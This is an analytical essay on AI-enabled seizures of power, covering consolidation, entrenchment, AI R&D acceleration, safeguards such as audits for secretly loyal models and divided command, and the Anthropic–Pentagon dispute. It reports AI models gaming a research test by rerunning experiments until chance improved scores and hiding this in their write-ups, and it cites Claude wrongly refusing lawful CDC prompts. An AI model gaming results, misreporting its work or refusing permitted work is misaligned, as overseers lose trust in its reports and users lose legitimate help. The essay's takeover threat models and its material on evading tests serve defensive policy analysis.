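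Most of the consolidation came before the seizure and took ten years, though the two would seem like one step to anyone who followed only that week's news. The near-certainty claim looks strongest here, because a president who can cancel an election against so little resistance will very probably keep power for years. But this is because the president has already dealt with the people who normally threaten a new ruler, and it has little to do with how fast AI works.

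Most such presidents might not get that far. Suppose this one had to win two elections, each with a 60 percent chance, and a court case over who commands the machines, with a 70 percent chance. Then 25 percent of presidents who began the programme would reach the cancelled election. If 95 percent of those kept power, the chance of secure control would be 24 percent measured from the start of the programme and 95 percent measured from the cancelled election.

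Entrenchment would still be a later step. If the machines obey the office of president, they will obey whoever wins the struggle for that office when the president dies.

### One country among several nuclear powers

In the third case, a group takes over a leading AI country that has nuclear weapons, and the group meets every condition within that country. Eight other countries have nuclear weapons.

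If the people who guard and launch the country's nuclear weapons obey the new rulers, the weapons will probably deter any foreign army that might have restored the old government. But the other nuclear powers are protected in the same way, so the rulers can't simply go on to conquer them.

To disarm its rivals, the regime would have to destroy almost everything they could retaliate with. Suppose they have twenty missile submarines at sea, and the regime has a 98 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all twenty is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so at least one would survive about a third of the time. A single submarine can carry dozens of warheads. If it launched eighty and the regime's defences stopped 95 percent of them, four would get through.

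AI might improve these odds by tracking submarines better, intercepting more missiles or disabling the systems that carry launch orders. But an attack that used the same method to find all twenty submarines could miss every one of them because of a single wrong assumption. The rulers could not rehearse the attack, so they would have to rely on their own AI's forecast. If they already controlled a whole country, they might well decide not to take the risk.

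Seizure and consolidation could therefore merge into one step inside the country while the contest with foreign powers continued for decades. The regime would not be entrenched until it won that contest or found a stable way to live with its rivals.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might avoid the nuclear problem by becoming so much richer than other countries that they could no longer threaten it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading AI country could reach more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. The essay presents its conclusions as tentative.

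Until now, countries have mostly grown exponentially, doubling their output about every thirty years, and two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. AGI and robots could change this, because a country could turn output into more workers, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

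*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. Taking the reciprocal gives 1/*Y*(*t*) = 1/*Y*₀ − *kt*, so the difference between the reciprocals of two economies' outputs never changes. Suppose world output starts at 100, with the leader producing 60 and everyone else 40. That difference is then 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. However large the leader becomes, the others' output stays below 120, three times its starting level. The leader reaches 99 percent of the total once its output has grown about two hundredfold. The equation eventually predicts infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

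This works only for a leader with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and grow as a larger bloc. The United States has about 25 percent. Forethought thinks AI could raise this above 50 percent, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold while other countries' output stayed the same, the American share would be 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

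No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt the leader too. Forethought imagines a break that temporarily cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. If economies were doubling every year or faster by then, the leader might recover quickly enough to think the break worthwhile.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They could hack its companies, take apart its robots, or learn from the output of AI systems it sells abroad. The leader's companies would also want to sell to them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies might earn the most from their AI by having it teach German workers to build advanced robots in Germany. Stopping this would take a huge, well-coordinated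 government effort. Forethought suggests a small group might make that effort after a coup, especially if obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy.

But a coup could drive away the country's allies. If the new rulers have only the country's own 25 percent, and the other 75 percent forms a trading bloc against them, then under the same equation the coup country can never grow past 37.5, while the bloc outgrows it. A coup might supply the coordination that a democratic alliance lacks but also break up the majority that made outgrowing the world possible.

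A commenter in the online discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would be less of a problem once AI does all the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak secrets or spy. They conclude that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before everyone else, and if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

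That last condition is a strong assumption, and Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. Nuclear threats deter invasion better than they deter growth, because no single year of falling behind would justify a nuclear war. But rivals that saw where the trend led could take less drastic steps, such as sabotaging data centres or blockading ports, and would have good reason to act early.

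Even if the leader did outgrow the rest of the world, it would need another step to make its power permanent, because the others could catch up once technology stopped advancing. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources could keep its share after losing its technological lead. In this scenario, outgrowing rivals is part of consolidation, and claiming resources in space helps with entrenchment.

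### How fast is AI research speeding up?

Both claims become more plausible if AI research accelerates enough to give one group an overwhelming lead. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but not significantly accelerating the whole process. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

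These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the October finding was about the overall pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was partly explaining a faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but a lab can release models more often without improving its best one any faster. Faisal (2026) also notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs without people.

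The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the company and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

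Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a foreign government that judged its rivals by their public products might react too late.

AI still can't do all of AI R&D by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played this down. Newer models that had probably seen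 the human method in their training data still failed to match it.

This result comes from one task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Still, it suggests that a company head in late 2026 would need human researchers to stay ahead, and those researchers could leak the plan or refuse to help.

Researchers disagree about how long this will last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could produce roughly ten years of progress in six months. If it could, a six-month lead would amount to roughly ten years of progress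 at the old pace. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, the same lead would amount to only about one year.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that, unless developers slow down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year". Christiano is worried about AI taking over for itself. Even if his estimate were applied to a human plotter, it would cover only the ability to seize power.

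### Chips, robots and factories

Faster research doesn't immediately produce more machines, and a shortage of chips limits research too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Some progress comes from using more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

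speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × chips for experiments)

and labour would have to rise to between four and nine times its former level. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out. By the same formula, a hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold.

A new ruler could not quickly build a domestic supply of chips. Essential steps in chip production happen in several countries, and the process depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought thinks any country that tried to do everything itself would suffer a massive short-term loss of productivity. The ruler could use existing data centres, but would have to divide their chips among surveillance, administration, military planning and research.

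Robots may be a tighter limit. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Replacing soldiers and power-station crews would take a great many robots that are much more capable.

How long that takes depends on how fast factories and robots can build more factories and robots. Forethought considers a hypothetical company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and tries to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. The table also includes a hypothetical ruler who has 10,000 military robots and wants a million.

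| Time to double | From 10,000 robots to 1 million | From $1 trillion of capital to $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 8.6 years |

Forethought's essay estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI and calls monthly doubling unlikely at that stage. A later note says fast enough doubling is more plausible if a software intelligence explosion comes first, because far better AI could design far better factories.

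A ruler might need only ten thousand robots, not a million, to be safe from allies, since that many could guard a palace and arrest several hundred officers in a night. Seizing power and defeating the ruling coalition are therefore the parts of the process most likely to merge. Doing without the rest of the population takes far more robots. If the number of robots doubled every year, dockers and power-station crews could still shut down the country several years after the officers had lost their chance to resist.

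## At which phase is an AI-enabled power grab easiest to prevent or reverse?

An AI-enabled power grab is probably easiest to prevent before anyone attempts it, while legislatures, courts, armies and companies can still decide whose orders AI systems follow. After a seizure, people who try to reverse it risk prison or civil war. But a ruler may be able to remove early safeguards, and most of them would not stop a government from gaining permanent control without breaking any rules.

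Halving the chance of any one of seizure, consolidation or entrenchment halves the chance of permanent control through a seizure. The choice of which phase to target therefore depends on what each reduction would require and whether anyone can achieve it.

Lawful governments can also entrench themselves, which complicates this a little. Suppose seizures contribute 1 percentage point to the chance of permanent control and lawful governments contribute 2. Halving the chance of seizure lowers the total from 3 to 2.5 percent, while halving the chance of entrenchment by either route lowers it to 1.5 percent. But preventing a seizure has a benefit that measures against entrenchment lack, because it also prevents a tyranny that would have fallen after thirty years.

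| Phase | Who can still act | Means | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a seizure | Companies, armies, legislatures, courts, voters | Rules for AI, audits, several suppliers, divided command | Slower work and some refused lawful orders |
| During a seizure | Officers, lawmakers, crowds, AI that refuses orders | Refusal, delay, a quick vote | Danger to those who act |
| During consolidation | Insiders, engineers, workers, foreign states | Removing the ruler, strikes, sanctions | Prison, war or a second dictator |
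| After entrenchment | Hardly anyone except the ruler | Limits that somebody set in advance | Less flexibility for earlier governments |

### Rules, audits and several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways to give more people the power to stop a coup. Under their rules, AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI or get around a company's security. No single person could direct enough military machines to stage a coup. Armies would buy AI from several independent developers, and the people who protect critical systems would get the strongest hacking tools before anyone else.

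Requiring several commanders to approve an order can make a coup harder, as an invented example shows. Suppose each commander has a 5 percent chance of being willing to join a coup. If the army's machines obey one commander, the plotters have a 5 percent chance of getting approval. If the machines require approval from any three of five commanders, who decide independently, the chance falls to about 0.12 percent. But if each commander is unreachable 10 percent of the time, the army will be unable to get three approvals for a lawful emergency order about 0.9 percent of the time. Most of the protection also disappears if a president picked all five commanders for their loyalty, because their decisions are then not independent.

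Buying from several developers can even increase the risk of a coup. Suppose five developers each supply a fifth of an army's robots, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of having supplied disloyal ones. If a coup needs most of the robots, at least three developers' machines must be disloyal, and the chance of that is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single supplier. But Davidson has suggested that a tenth of the machines could be enough if the rest did nothing. One disloyal developer would then be sufficient, and the chance of at least one among the five is almost 10 percent. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal machines will detect or resist the disloyal ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest having different developers' systems monitor one another.

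Because a secretly loyal model may pass behavioural tests, Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see its internal workings, its training data, and the training code with its change history. They would split the development process between teams, and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that others could detect tampering. These measures have to work against a company's own chief executive, who can usually demand access to anything. Testers should also try to steal an unrestricted model and to plant a secret loyalty, as a plotter would.

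Coup plots are harder to monitor for than requests to build a bomb, because the same request can have a legitimate purpose. Someone searching for flaws in an army's software could be preparing an attack or doing routine maintenance, and a plan to win over legislators could be ordinary lobbying. Reviewers may need to look at many sessions together, and consider the user's job, to see a pattern.

Wider access to AI can prevent one group from having capabilities that nobody else has, but it can also arm terrorists and foreign enemies. Davidson and colleagues would therefore share AI that is good at political strategy widely, including with all political parties. They would keep weapons research restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.

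### What AI companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control of society. The reasoning is close to that of Davidson and colleagues. Past power grabs needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, who could refuse, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to provide a similar check. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

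The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, are less specific. They list mass surveillance among the harms the models should never facilitate and commit OpenAI to preventing uses that erode participation in civic processes, but they don't give the models a comparable test for a power grab.

A test of legitimacy has an important advantage over a rule to follow the law, because a ruler who controls the legislature can rewrite the law. AI systems that follow the law would then help consolidate a regime they would have refused to install. But judging legitimacy is much harder than checking a statute, and the company that trains the model gets to define the term.

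Published rules are also weak evidence of how models behave. In the PowerBench tests, language models refused fewer than a quarter of requests to take power from someone else. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution, and governments are among the customers for specialised models.

### Can a supplier restrain a government?

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War tested whether an AI supplier can check a government by limiting how it uses the supplier's models, though neither side was attempting a coup. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

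The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the department had used special versions of Claude under a policy that ruled out both uses. This limit was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, enforce the policy technically, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

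In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop all but two. It kept one on autonomous killing because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough, and one on surveillance because it thought existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop these too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

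Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that needed to phase them out six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Several agencies began to comply that day.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation violated the law Hegseth had cited. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting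 down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

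Whoever wins in the end, the limits barely constrained the department. Judge Lin noted that it was free to choose another supplier. It planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, as Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports, about seven months after the deadline. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Davidson and colleagues had correctly given terms of service as an example of a safeguard that a government can't alter on its own, but the department didn't need to alter the terms because it could use another supplier.

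A rule that Congress imposed on every supplier would be harder to escape. Even a refusal that fails can warn others. Anthropic's refusal led to two court cases that made the government's reasons public, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Officials planning something illegal would want to avoid that attention. But Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other companies draw the same conclusion, they are less likely to refuse.

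### Six hours in Seoul

In South Korea, people stopped a seizure of power after it had begun. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demanded it. Soldiers and police surrounded the assembly building, but some lawmakers climbed over the fence, and staff inside piled furniture against the doors. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

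Many of the troops were reluctant. One colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that a superior had ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building, and that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading there. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

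The criminal courts took longer. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the court confirmed a seven-year sentence for offences that included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate and using the presidential guards to resist arrest. Yoon was still appealing a life sentence for rebellion at the time.

Robots that obeyed President Yoon could have made the attempt succeed. They could have sealed the building within minutes, and no colonel would have held back the reinforcements. The vote needed 151 members, so keeping out 40 more would have been enough. When investigators came for Yoon in early January 2025, his guards turned them away, but most of the guards offered no resistance when the investigators came back twelve days later. Robots that obeyed Yoon would presumably have resisted both times.

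Machines that refused unlawful orders might have ended the attempt sooner, but a general instruction to follow the law would have been hard to apply at eleven that night. A South Korean president can lawfully declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule this declaration invalid. Narrower rules would have been much easier to apply, such as never keeping lawmakers out of the Assembly and treating a vote against martial law as immediately binding.

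Replacing soldiers with machines also removes the middle ground between obeying and refusing. In Seoul, soldiers obeyed slowly and reluctantly, and that was enough to save the Assembly. A fleet of machines running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. Officials would have decided which when they wrote the specification, perhaps years earlier, so the best time to stop such a coup would be when the army was buying the machines.

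### Is there a window after a seizure?

A group that has just taken power usually still needs people, so opponents may have time to reverse the seizure. Past dictators were most at risk in their first year. An open seizure also removes some of the doubt that normally protects rulers. Allies can't be sure what a minister's dismissal means, but everyone would recognize robots surrounding parliament as a seizure of power.

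Relying on this window is risky. It may close before the seizure, as in the case of the elected president who automated the army before cancelling an election. Insiders lose leverage as machines take over their work, and surveillance makes it dangerous for them to find out who else would resist. Even a long window can be terrible for the people living through it. Myanmar's opposition was still fighting almost five years after the coup there.

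Removing the ruler may also fail to reverse the seizure, because whoever arrests the ruler may soon control the ruler's AI systems and decide to keep them. Even without such systems, regimes often outlast their rulers. To reverse the seizure, the rebels would have to divide control of the systems or switch them off, and they might not trust one another enough to do either.

It is therefore more useful to preserve the window in advance than to rely on it as a plan. One way is to give courts and legislatures their own AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in the legislature and sharing information about AI projects with members of all major parties. A small parliamentary staff with good AI could read thousands of contracts, find out who commands which machines, and warn if control was shifting to one office. The staff's AI should run on computers that the executive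 can't turn off.

This would help most against a gradual removal of legal limits, which opponents often notice too late. It would help much less once the ruler had an obedient army, since even an excellent legal opinion can't stop a drone that isn't designed to obey the court. If the army's machines did treat court orders as binding, judges could enforce their own rulings, which they have never been able to do, but a ruler would then have even more reason to pack the court first.

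Another safeguard is to keep people in the security forces, because they can refuse orders. Keeping them in every role would be expensive, and a country that did so might lose a war against a more automated enemy. But refusals matter most in a few places, such as police units near parliament, the crews that arm and repair the robots, and the offices that issue the robots' command codes. A country could automate its border defences and still require human police in the capital. The people in these jobs must be able to stop the robots, because a guard who only watches them on a screen can't block an order by refusing it.

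### Coup-proofing the legislature

Dictators have long organised their armed forces so that no part of them can overthrow the ruler, a practice called coup-proofing. They create guard units outside the normal chain of command, rotate commanders, and set one security agency to watch another. Democracies could use the same methods to protect institutions from rulers. For example, the legislature could have a guard that answers to its speaker and uses machines from a company that sells nothing to the army. The opposition and the supreme court could each receive a tamper-proof record of who has authority over the army's machines.

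In the invented case, the deputy defence minister controlled all the drones guarding the capital. A separate parliamentary guard with only a few dozen drones might have lost a battle against them, but the battle would have given the provincial generals, who were waiting to see who would win, reason to doubt that the minister had already won.

This kind of protection has risks. The political scientist Erica De Bruin has found that rival security forces make coups more likely to fail, but creating a new one can provoke a coup by officers who resent it. Rival forces may also fight each other, and armies that a ruler has divided to prevent coups tend to perform worse in war. A democracy could reduce these dangers by setting up the guard before a crisis and keeping it small and purely defensive.

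### Expiry dates and reviews

An entrenched regime is by definition one that nobody can foresee a realistic way to end, so reversal is almost impossible. The regime could still end through an event nobody predicted, or because its ruler chooses to give up power and still can. Any deliberate measures therefore have to be in place before the regime is entrenched.

Legislatures have used expiry dates to control armies for centuries. From 1689, England's Parliament passed laws on army discipline that lasted only about a year, so the crown had to keep calling Parliament to renew them. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. A legislature could control military machines in the same way, with command codes that expire each year unless it renews them. But deadlock in the legislature, or an enemy that kept it from meeting, could disarm the country.

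An expiry date written into law offers much less protection. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazis controlled the Reichstag, which renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The date would have constrained Hitler only if the people deciding on renewal had been independent of him.

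The same is true of a constitution that AI enforces. Suppose its founders require a review every 25 years, and each review has a 10 percent chance of changing a particular clause. The clause has about a 1.5 percent chance of surviving unchanged for a thousand years. If the AI system is allowed to choose and brief the reviewers, and this cuts the chance of a change to 0.1 percent per review, the clause has a 96 percent chance of surviving that long, which makes it practically permanent despite the reviews.

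### When safeguards fail or do harm

Davidson and colleagues admit that people in power can remove many of these safeguards. But they argue that removing some of them would require the consent of others, who could resist, and that a well-justified safeguard that imposes little burden leaves a leader with fewer excuses. They also suspect that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Suppose 80 of every 100 leaders who would like unchecked power are opportunists like this, and the other 20 are determined. A safeguard that any determined leader could dismantle would still stop the 80 opportunists. Nobody knows the real proportions, but on this argument safeguards can be useful even if they aren't permanent.

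Safeguards can also obstruct lawful government. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. Refusals in a war could lead to deaths. If an army's machines received 100,000 orders a day and wrongly refused one in a million, they would refuse a lawful order about every ten days, whereas an order to surround parliament might come once a century or never. Commanders would soon ask for the refusals to stop. This is a reason to prefer narrow rules about parliaments, courts and polling stations, which would rarely interfere with fighting a foreign enemy.

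Another objection is that safeguards can protect the people who design them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. One of his under secretaries said the company's leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time for permission to make an exception. According to the court record, Anthropic had no technical means of stopping an operation. But a company that could stop the operations of an army that depended on its AI would have a dangerous amount of power that no voter had given it. This is a reason for legislatures to set the limits and for courts or several independent bodies to enforce them.

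A well-meant safeguard can protect a dictator. AI systems that refuse to take part in any coup would also refuse to help officers remove a tyrant, as the German plotters of July 1944 tried to do. A rule to protect the legislature's right to meet is better than a rule to protect the government of the day, but it still helps a ruler who has filled the legislature with supporters. Designers could put an expiry date on the safeguards so that later generations could correct such mistakes, but plotters could then wait for the safeguards to expire.
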